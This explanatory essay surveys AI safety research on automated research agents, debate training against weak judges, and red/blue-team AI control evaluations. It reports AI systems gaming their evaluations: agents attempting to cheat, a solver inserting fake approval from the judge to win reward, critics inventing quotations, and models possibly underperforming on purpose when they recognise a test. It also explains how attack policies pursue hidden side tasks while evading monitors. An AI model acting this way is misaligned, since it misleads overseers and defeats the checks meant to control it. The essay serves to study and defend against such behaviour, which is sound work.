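Several of these choices took careful work. For the code dataset, Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem was. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it, checking that the labels were right and that the benchmark provoked the intended behavior rather than confusion about the task. They also decided to treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different failures, and tested the deception methods only on lying under pressure.

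The effect of such choices is clearest in runs where Chen and colleagues changed them. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. In a larger test with jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. The agents worked just as diligently with one benchmark as with several, but they found methods that worked more broadly only when they were given a combined score.

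The rules for accepting a submission can matter as much as the benchmark. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in GLM-4-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Their highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 out of 100, but it failed the evaluation because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had added the refusal check in advance because they expected that the easiest way to make the model look safer would be to have it refuse more. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with more than twice the score. Such rules also guard against cheating, which the agents attempted in both studies.

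Wen and colleagues see evaluation design as the new bottleneck. They want metrics, data and models on which agents can keep raising the score without overfitting to the setting. Similarly, Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct research agents, offers some support from outside Anthropic's own experiments. It reports that people still play a pivotal part in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas.

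Part of designing an evaluation may also become execution. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to foresee which benchmark will lead to methods that generalize, and they recommend using as many as possible. Agents could compare the benchmarks if someone supplied a trusted test of generalization. No such test exists for failures that nobody has observed yet. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and an agent that must wait days for each score can't make up for poor choices by trying 150 methods.

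## Training debaters against a weak judge

The agents in the two Anthropic studies worked in settings that people had already finished designing. Researchers who train models to debate have had to keep changing their designs, because training exposes weaknesses in the rules that nobody had noticed.

In most of the debate experiments described so far, the models argued with whatever skill they already had. Training uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, and over many updates a model learns to do whatever earns those rewards. Exploiting a mistake the judge makes only occasionally can therefore become the model's main strategy.

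### Earlier attempts

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The reward for an argument was the judge's score for that answer minus its score for the other one. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had been bad at responding to an opponent. Training made the arguments more persuasive. The judge learned alongside the debaters from questions with known answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But its accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill, so the gain probably came mostly from training the judge. The researchers would have penalized long quotations if the debaters had started quoting much more of the story, but the amount they quoted stayed about the same.

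Arnesen and colleagues' 4-point gain in judge accuracy is better evidence for training debaters, because their judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned. They had Llama 3 8B write pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate and trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. They also compared three formulas for turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Using the confidence directly worked best, and models trained with its logarithm or log-odds won only 41% and 42% of debates against that version. Comparing the formulas is execution and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a win rate only measures how well a model persuades the judge.

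In both projects, the experimenters told each debater which of two answers to defend, whereas a developer usually wants a model that finds a good answer itself.

### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style math problems, with a critic present only during training. Each round of debate has five steps:

1. The model being trained, which is in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
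2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and judges whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
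5. Both rewards update the model, while the judge stays frozen, meaning that it never changes.

The solver and critic can reason privately at any length, and the judge sees only what they show it. The baseline leaves out the critic, and the ceiling run replaces the judge with an answer key. Outside the ceiling run, the researchers use the true answers only for measurement.

The model started out slightly less accurate than the judge on these problems but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker judge was supervising a stronger model. After training, only the solver's first answer matters. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

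### Rising reward and falling accuracy

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became less reliable, as measured by the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the true answers. The solver had learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or by an opponent who found no errors. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

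One problem from late in the baseline run concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. This assumes that letter 9 always comes next, but it might already have been typed, or might arrive later in the afternoon. Counting those cases gives 704. The solver's answer also included made-up approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

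With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was about two points higher than the baseline's, and the 45% performance gap recovered is based on this difference. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they admit that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

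The rewards affected the critic's behavior more than its instructions did. Under one version of the prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and criticize only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, since conceding earned no reward. A prompt to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behavior. Prompt wording had mattered in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, but here enough training seems to have erased its effect.

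Training with rewards also overrode harmful instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction but reached a similar peak, because it could win more easily by solving the problem. They call this a relatively mild test and leave to future work the case where a model has learned to misbehave in training.

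### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself. The baseline solver quickly learned to exploit this judge. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding on further rounds without training.

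The weakened judge with two rounds of argument started less reliable than the normal judge with one round, but it deteriorated at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than initial reliability for keeping accuracy up. If so, testing a judge once before training starts would not measure the more important property.

Judging improved even though the arguments were often poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver replied with bold type, capitals and accusations. Such arguments are acceptable if only the first answer matters, but debate's supporters have a more careful exchange in mind.

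In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to compare debate rules without any training. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a judge scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples then stands in for training. In the simplest version with a critic, the aim is to find the solution a that maximizes

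min over c of J(a, c)

where J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in solution a after reading critique c. This is the solution that holds up best against its most damaging critique. At about $500 per question for the debaters, the method isn't especially cheap.

Choosing the coding solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic, but adding a critic prevented this. A reply to the critique raised accuracy further on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

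That last result conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the critic and solver must be trained together. In their preliminary runs, critics that were not trained alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. Both findings are tentative, since Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used 28 questions and Kenton and colleagues give few details of theirs. A fixed critic may work until the solver learns to get around it, which could take far more optimization than picking the best of ten or twenty samples.

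### The word limit

In the first debate runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and the judge tended to favor longer arguments. Soon the critic was winning on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set a word limit on critiques, which they stated in the prompt and enforced with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

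The 100-word limit gives a critic room to point out that a solution relies on a value that can't occur, as one did in a published transcript, but it may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error to a judge who needs each step spelled out. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they would like a less restrictive remedy.

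Choosing how many words to allow was execution. An AI agent told to raise accuracy could have tried different limits as easily as it tries different learning rates, and found that anything from 50 to 150 words worked about equally well. It could also have found that a limit was needed, because accuracy measured against the answer key was collapsing.

Deciding what kind of remedy to try is closer to judgment, though with an answer key the wrong choices are cheap. Kenton and colleagues made several changes for sensible reasons, and some of them failed:

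| Change | Why it might help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge compares two solutions, with no critic | A correct solution might expose the error in a wrong one | The solver exploited the judge faster than in the baseline |
| The solver writes short numbered steps, with no critic | The judge can check one small step at a time | Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly |
| The solver replies to the critique, normal judge | The solver can correct false claims | No advantage over a critique alone |
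| The solver replies to the critique, weakened judge | The judge needs more help | The judge stayed more reliable and accuracy was higher |

An experienced researcher might well have expected the first two changes to work. Theory is not a dependable guide either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models under a debate protocol meant to draw out truthful reasoning. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but report that the incentives still went wrong.

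The answer key doesn't show whether the word limit is too strict. Kenton and colleagues scored only final answers to math problems, where a critic can often win by naming one bad step. Explaining why an experiment would give misleading results could take much longer. Anyone who wants to use debate to critique experiments has to guess how many good criticisms a 150-word limit would exclude, because the math results provide almost no evidence on this.

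The answer key also affected the result indirectly. The solver and critic never trained on it, but the researchers could see accuracy when they decided which rules to keep. They therefore chose their debate protocol partly because it worked on problems with known answers.

### A similar experiment with a different result

At about the same time, another team trained debaters on competition math, also with a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

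A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the solver needs only a difference in reward between good and bad attempts. If the judge gives correct solutions an average of 0.15 and wrong ones 0.05, it rejects nearly everything, but the solver still learns to prefer correct solutions. The other experiment went fairly well as measured by the accuracy of the answers a developer would keep, even though the judge's reliability was poor.

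Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the other team's task was. That team's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could solve nearly all of the problems before training, and the solutions were also easy to check. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their own model still had to learn both to solve harder problems and to criticize solutions.

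This explanation is plausible but untested. The two experiments also used different models, judges, training methods and length limits, and the other team's published curves come from a single random seed. The results are also closer than they look, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment exploited the judge too until they restricted its length. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both experiments, still count preventing this exploitation as an open problem. Running each protocol on the other team's problems would test the explanation directly, and that work is execution. Choosing a task with enough room for improvement had to come first, and the other team's experience suggests this is easy to get wrong.

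### Training without an answer key

A developer who used the same protocol to train a model to propose experiments would have no list of right answers to check against. The developer could still plot the reward, but a rising reward would not show that accuracy was improving, since in the baseline the reward rose while accuracy fell. Testing on new problems, the usual way to catch overfitting, would not help much, because the reward rose on those too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks that fool the judge carry over easily because a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

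Some warning signs are visible without an answer key. Anyone reading the baseline solutions would notice the fake remarks from the judge. Other signs are ambiguous. The judge's evaluations became shorter in the baseline, but with the weakened judge they became shorter under every protocol, including the one that worked best. A critic that wins 95% of debates may be exploiting the judge, or the solver may be wrong that often.

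The developer also wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline, because finding its peak accuracy requires an answer key. That peak is about two points below debate's, but if nobody could find it, debate's ability to hold its accuracy would matter far more than the two points. It is unknown whether debate would hold its accuracy on a task without an answer key, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones where no objective answer exists.

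They propose training smaller models and using the verdicts of a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Setting a word limit would then be execution again, because the limit could be checked against the stronger judge's verdicts. But a developer training its most capable model has no stronger judge. And if the stronger judge also favors long or emphatic critiques, anyone using its verdicts to choose a word limit would probably set it too high.

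## How red and blue teams share a control evaluation

In a control evaluation, the red team is assigned to find weaknesses from the start, and the blue team needs safeguards that withstand these attacks without blocking useful work. In debate training, by contrast, the models exploited the judge because doing so earned them reward, and the researchers found out afterward.

### Roles and tasks

*Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) describes a test in which an attack policy replaces the ordinary AI agent. An attack policy is a model that the red team has set up to pursue a harmful objective while doing legitimate work.

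Researchers call the legitimate work the main task and the harmful objective the side task. BashArena, a setting Redwood Research released in 2025, has 637 main tasks in computer administration and four side tasks, each a serious security failure. Redwood explains in *BashArena and Control Setting Design* that a side task should almost never happen by accident, because a reviewer who finds one has to be sure it was deliberate. Redwood checked this by running two models honestly on all 637 main tasks, and each model accidentally caused one of the failures once.

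In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* (Soto, 2025), the blue team first decides on its safeguards and writes them down. The red team then builds a model to defeat them, and the evaluation runs that model against the safeguards in an environment that stands in for the real deployment.

### Two scores

Redwood measures usefulness on a scale set by two models, a weaker one that the blue team trusts and a stronger one that it doesn't:

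usefulness = (score with safeguards − trusted model's score) / (untrusted model's score − trusted model's score)

Usefulness has the same form as the performance gap recovered. If the trusted model scores 30% on the main tasks, the untrusted model 60%, and the untrusted model with safeguards 54%, usefulness is 0.8. A blue team that gives all the work to the trusted model gets 0, and one that blocks everything gets −1.

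For safety, *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* counts a win for the blue team when the safeguards catch an attack, and a win for the red team when the attack policy completes its side task uncaught:

safety = blue wins / (blue wins + red wins)

The safety score excludes attempts that neither succeed nor get caught. If the safeguards catch 60 of 100 attempts, 20 succeed and 20 fail without being caught, safety is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Counting the uncaught failures as safe would raise it to 80%. Refusals also distort the score, because a capable model that often refuses to attack looks much like a weak attacker.

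Safeguards that flagged every run would catch every attack, so researchers also limit how many honest runs the safeguards may flag. Redwood reports results for BashArena with a 4% limit but considers 1% or even 0.1% more plausible in practice. The published results use 4% partly because estimating safety at the lower limits would take far more runs.

### The worst attack sets the score

An AI system working against its developers could choose when and how to attack. Olmo and colleagues point out that average results won't determine the risk if the attacker picks especially promising opportunities. The blue team should therefore judge a safeguard by its result against the best attack available:

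safety of safeguard b = min over a of s(b, a)

The score s(b, a) measures safety when safeguard b faces attack a. The blue team wants the safeguard whose lowest score across all attacks is highest. This is called a minimax problem because the blue team is minimizing the maximum harm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same form to train image classifiers. An inner search looks for the changes to an image that cause the most error, and an outer search adjusts the classifier to reduce that error.

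The numbers in the next table are invented. They show safety for three safeguards that keep the same amount of useful work.

| Safeguard (invented) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst of three | Attack 4 | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% | 94% | 88% | 48% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 82% | 70% | 81% | 70% |

While the red team knows only three attacks, A ranks first and C last. When it finds the fourth, A drops to last and B rises to first, although the safeguards are unchanged. The average over all four attacks would still put A first, at 81.5%, and B last, at 80.5%. That average would be a sensible measure if the attacker chose attacks at random.

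The result also depends on who moves last. If the red team chooses its attack after seeing the safeguard, the blue team can guarantee only 74%, by using B. If the blue team could see the attack first, it would use A against the first three attacks and C against the fourth, and would never score below 81%. The guaranteed score is never higher when the red team moves last than when the blue team does. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* recommends letting the red team move last because nobody knows in advance how a deployed system would attack, so a safeguard has to withstand many possible attacks.

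### Why more searching can only lower the score

A red team tries some of the attacks that are possible, never all of them. The minimum over the attacks it has tried can't be lower than the minimum over all possible attacks:

min over attacks tried of s(b, a) ≥ min over all attacks of s(b, a)

The measured score is therefore an upper bound on true safety. A newly found attack lowers the score if it is the worst so far, as it was for A and B, and otherwise does not change it, as with C.

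Researchers who test image classifiers face the same limit. Checking every small change that might fool a classifier is computationally intractable, so they run an attack and report the classifier's accuracy under that attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack gives a lower figure and a tighter bound.

The inequality applies to true success rates, but measured rates are noisy. The attack that looks best will have succeeded partly by luck, like the best of the many methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried, so the safeguard will look worse than it is. Rerunning that attack on fresh tasks may raise the safeguard's score. Researchers can reduce this problem by developing attacks on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. The bound also assumes that the red team has no abilities the real system would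 lack, and it covers only the setting tested.

Scores from different red teams are difficult to compare because each score depends on how hard the team searched for attacks. A safeguard that scores 90% after a weekend of attacks may well be worse than one that scores 80% after a month. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the more basic question of when attack success rates count as measurements of safety.

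### Searching for attacks

Once the safeguards and the definition of failure are fixed, a program can usually check whether an attack succeeded. The red team's work then takes the form of execution, since the team can change the attack and try again, in the same kind of loop that AI agents used to raise the performance gap recovered.

A little direct evidence suggests that agents can do this work without much human help. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* reports a trial in which an AI agent worked for each team, with and without feedback from a person. The feedback multiplied the blue team's odds of winning by about 1.33, enough to raise safety from 75% to 80%. The effect on the red team was small enough to be noise. But the trial tested only one pair of models, with GPT-5 as attacker and Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor. The person's ideas may also have failed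 to help the red team because the attacker couldn't carry them out well, in which case a stronger attacker might have benefited more. The trial also did not measure threat modeling, which is deciding which dangers to test for.

The decisions that Bowkis and colleagues identify in automated red teaming all affect the minimax score. If an agent never looks for some kind of behavior, it leaves out the attacks that depend on it, and the score stays high. If the agent builds an environment that gives the model no realistic chance to misbehave, its attacks will fail for the wrong reason. If it misreads a transcript, it may record a successful attack as a failure. The final report might read "no successful attack found" without mentioning how narrow the search was. Bowkis and colleagues add that these details affect larger judgments, such as whether the experiment is valid and how much its evidence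 overlaps with other evidence.

Overlap in agents' blind spots matters when many of them search at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they share the same blind spots and so either all find it or all miss it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same weights and training data to make correlated mistakes, much as panels of identical debate judges do.

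### When to stop

A red team's search for attacks can't show by itself that it was thorough enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a negative goal because defenders have to show that no attack works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It adds that the red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome.

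Software testers have a partial answer. They often run programs that generate test inputs automatically, and they too have to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of discovery as a species and borrows statistics from ecology to estimate how likely the next test is to find a new one. A simple version is

chance of a new discovery ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If six kinds of successful attack have each appeared exactly once in 200 attempts, the next attempt has roughly a 3% chance of revealing a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends this estimate to predict the risk remaining after further tests, which would help a team decide whether to pay for another week of testing. But the estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same process as the earlier ones, while a red team changes its approach as it learns and another attacker might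 try different strategies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the limits of a clean result can be calculated, not just judged. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But it is almost no evidence against a failure rate of one in 10,000, because a system with that rate would pass about 97% of the time.

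Kaur extends the analysis to adaptive and automated red teaming. There, a result's weight as evidence depends on how much more often the procedure would produce a failure under one hypothesis about the system than under the other. This is useful because it makes a team say which failure rates it has ruled out. But someone still has to estimate those probabilities, which is hardest for attacks that nobody has thought of.

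One way to estimate what a red team misses is to plant a weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying an image classifier's defense so that it is certainly vulnerable, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense is robust. A control team could similarly plant a weakness for the red team to find. Checking whether the red team finds it would be execution, but choosing weaknesses that resemble the unknown ones would take judgment.

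People also disagree about what "thorough enough" means, so they can accept the same test results and still differ on whether the red team should stop. In a discussion of *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, one commenter asked how anyone could be 99.9% sure, rather than 70% sure, that a red team had caught everything. Another replied that the team needs only a representative sample of the best attacks, as long as the blue team hasn't fitted its safeguards to the ones found. Suppose 20 attacks look equally promising and the safeguards stop 19 of them. A system that can't tell which one works would get caught 95% of the time. The minimax score would be 0% if the remaining attack always succeeded, because it measures the safeguards against the attacker's best option.

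### The rules and who sets them

A control evaluation is simple to describe, but Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* reports that it turned out to be far more complicated than expected. Much of the complication is in the rules that someone has to set before either team begins.

| Rule | What someone has to decide | A choice researchers have made |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which work represents the deployment | 637 administration tasks written by a language model |
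| Failures | Which outcomes count as harm and how to detect them | Four failures that people designed by hand |
| Order of play | Who moves last | The red team, against finished safeguards |
| Knowledge | What each side sees | The blue team knows the failures but not the tests for the main tasks |
| Permissions | What each side may change | The blue team can't alter the model's permissions during a run |
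| False alarms | How many honest runs the safeguards may flag | 4% in one evaluation, 5% in another |

The choice of tasks can change the result considerably. Olmo and colleagues treated one setting, LinuxArena, as the deployment and tried to predict its safety scores. Predictions from attacks run in BashArena had a typical error of 10.1 percentage points. The error was 3.6 points when a language model simulated the deployment's own tasks and responses. The larger error is about the same size as the best safeguard's 10-point lead over the second best in the invented table before the fourth attack.

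Defining a failure was hard even for specialists. An early test for one side task in BashArena listed particular ways of causing the failure, which gave the blue team a checklist. Redwood concluded that tests should check for the harmful effect instead. Language models of the time could write usable main tasks but not reliable side tasks, which need precise wording because both teams would exploit any ambiguity. That fits the division between execution and judgment, though newer models may do better.

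The ban on changing permissions makes up for a flaw in the setting. A blue team could have ruled out three of the four failures by withdrawing a single permission, which lowered the model's score on the main tasks only from 59% to 55%. Redwood wanted to study deployments in which safety measures reduce performance more than that. Redwood prefers to fix such flaws, but fixes often created new ones, and it expects smarter models to find more.

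The rules also determine what an attack proves. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* holds that an attack outside a defense's stated limits may be valuable research but does not break the defense. For image classifiers, that limit could be one number, the largest change an attacker may make to a picture. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate for large language models, so more depends on whoever writes the rules.

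Both teams have a reason to skew the choice of tasks and the definition of failure. A blue team would benefit from tasks that offer few chances to do harm, and a red team would benefit from a definition of failure so broad that it includes honest work. Soto proposes that an impartial green team make these choices and consult outside experts. The green team would also decide which models in a deployment the red team may replace with hostile ones, though Soto says there is not yet a clear rule for this.

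## Deciding what attacker to assume

A red team's successful attack in a control evaluation is informative only if the AI system the team represents could have carried it out. Control researchers therefore have to decide how capable that system is, what information it has, how many chances it gets and who helps it. They avoid having to decide whether it would try to attack at all.

### Could it succeed if it tried?

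A developer who asks whether a system would attack has to form a view of its motives. A developer who asks whether it could succeed if it tried can run a test. A short formula connects the two questions:

P(harm) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

The probability that the system attempts an attack can't exceed 1, so the probability that its best attack succeeds is an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the best attack gets past the safeguards 2% of the time. A researcher who thinks there is a 1% chance that the system would try puts the risk at 0.02%, and a colleague who thinks the chance is 50% puts it at 1%, but both can accept that the risk from one opportunity is at most 2%. If that is low enough, they don't need to agree about the system's motives. Otherwise, they have to improve the safeguards or go back to debating motives.

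Researchers also no longer need to decide whether a system's good behavior in tests is sincere. That judgment is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A control evaluation doesn't rely on the system's good behavior, so its conclusion doesn't change if that behavior was an act.

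A model that recognizes a test could still distort the answer to the new question by underperforming. According to Kumari, Anthropic's report says that a model might do this because it is reluctant to act dishonestly, or because it wants less monitoring or a better chance of being deployed. Either way, a red team using that model would underestimate its abilities. The red team can use a different model of similar ability or plan the attacks itself, but it must argue that the substitute is as capable as the original.

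The worst-case assumption also doesn't specify the attacker's goal. Without a theory of the system's motives, researchers can't rank its possible goals by likelihood, so they have to choose which harms to test by severity.

### Ciphers that the enemy can study

Cryptographers have made a similar assumption for more than a century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use indefinitely. The second was that the system, meaning the tables, code books and devices, had to be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which the correspondents could memorize and change, had to stay secret.

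Kerckhoffs argued that even if an army didn't suspect its clerks of treachery, a system shared with too many people could be compromised in any engagement that one of them took part in. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a shorter version from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory: "The enemy knows the system."

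Control researchers apply the same principle when they show the red team the safeguards. They also need an equivalent of the key, something that even the worst-case attacker can't know. One candidate is a random choice of which outputs a person will check.

Modern cryptographers specify the attacker in more detail. The weakest attacker sees only encrypted messages, while a stronger one also has the original text of some of them, and a stronger one still can obtain the encrypted form of any message it chooses. The attacker also has a limited amount of computation. In one standard test, it picks two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if

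max over attackers limited to t steps of P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is negligibly small. This definition doesn't mention any method of attack. It covers every attacker within the limit, including one that uses a technique nobody has thought of, whereas a red team's result covers only the attacks it tried. In return, cryptographers usually have to assume, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are hard.

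Assuming unlimited computation makes the attacker as strong as possible, but very few ciphers are secure against such an attacker. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that every theoretically unbreakable cipher has the same requirements as the one-time pad. A one-time pad needs a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Kerckhoffs had already conceded that his requirements ruled out a mathematically unbreakable system, and he settled for one that was unbreakable in practice.

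Within practical limits, cryptographers can overestimate the attacker with little downside. If nobody knows a quicker way than trying keys, an attacker testing a trillion keys per second would need about 5 billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. An attacker a million times faster would still need 5 trillion years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. AI safeguards have no equivalent of key length, and protecting against a slightly stronger attacker may mean blocking more useful work.

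### An attacker fixed by an authority

Nuclear regulators can't rely on mathematics to cover every attacker, so an authority writes down which ones a facility has to withstand. This description is called a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) recommends that a country produce one in five steps:

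1. Go through the national threat assessment and keep the adversaries that might commit a sufficiently harmful act.
2. Group them into types and describe what each type can do.
3. Adjust the descriptions for policy, including how cautious the country wants to be and what protection would cost.
4. Tailor them to the particular facility.
5. Consult other authorities and affected parties, after which the lead authority makes the final decision.

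Under the IAEA's guide, authorities may exclude an adversary that has neither the motivation nor the intention to attack, but they should be cautious about excluding a highly capable one on this basis alone. They also shouldn't exclude an adversary because existing security would stop it. An operator might later remove a security measure if the design basis threat no longer included any adversary it was needed to stop. Control researchers face the same problem if they leave out an attack because a current safeguard blocks it.

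The guide also requires the attacker's attributes to form a combination that could credibly occur in one adversary, so authorities shouldn't simply collect the most extreme attribute of each adversary they consider. A red team could easily break this rule by assuming an attacker with unlimited time, perfect knowledge and flawless coordination. Authorities may then adjust the credible attacker's assumed abilities, which caution tends to raise and a comparison of costs and benefits may lower. Under the guide, they should record why they excluded each adversary and reconsider if relevant new information arrives.

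The impartial green team that Soto proposes for control evaluations would do much of this authority's job. But it would have only a few incidents to learn from, whereas nuclear authorities can draw on intelligence reports and a history of attacks. The team would also have to decide whether to publish its description of the attacker. The IAEA tells countries to protect their descriptions as sensitive information, since they could help an adversary work out which attacks a facility is not designed to stop. Publishing a description of an AI attacker would let outside researchers challenge it, but the text might end up in the training data of later models.

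### Rules that real attackers wouldn't follow

Researchers may also choose an attacker because it is convenient to study. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They found well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only by a small fixed amount, often too little for a person to notice. Many of the papers presented their defenses as improvements in security, yet Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible.

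A common example was a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. But anyone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign or knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning. Stop signs blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's coauthors, had helped introduce the rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that the solutions would carry over to other problems. The best solutions don't seem to have carried over. The leading defense for images of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within the rules, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed legible.

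Improving a defense under fixed rules is largely execution. The mistake was in the rules, which assumed an attacker that nobody had much reason to expect, and no score measured whether they were realistic. AI agents working under the same rules could have produced better defenses much faster, but those defenses would have been designed for the same unlikely attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions, and naming at least one real system where such an attacker makes sense. Control researchers can only partly follow this advice, because they are often preparing for AI systems that don't exist yet.

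### What the red team still has to assume

Setting motive aside leaves most of the attacker's description unwritten. The attributes that the IAEA asks authorities to consider translate fairly well into questions about an AI system:

| Attribute | What nuclear authorities consider | What control researchers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practical experience, planning and computer skills | How well the system performs at its best |
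| Knowledge | Site layout, procedures and security plans | What it knows about the safeguards and the people running them |
| Opportunity | Access, tools and persistence | How many chances it gets and whether it can wait for a good one |
| Allies | Size of the group, insiders and outside supporters | Whether it can cooperate with copies of itself, other models or people |

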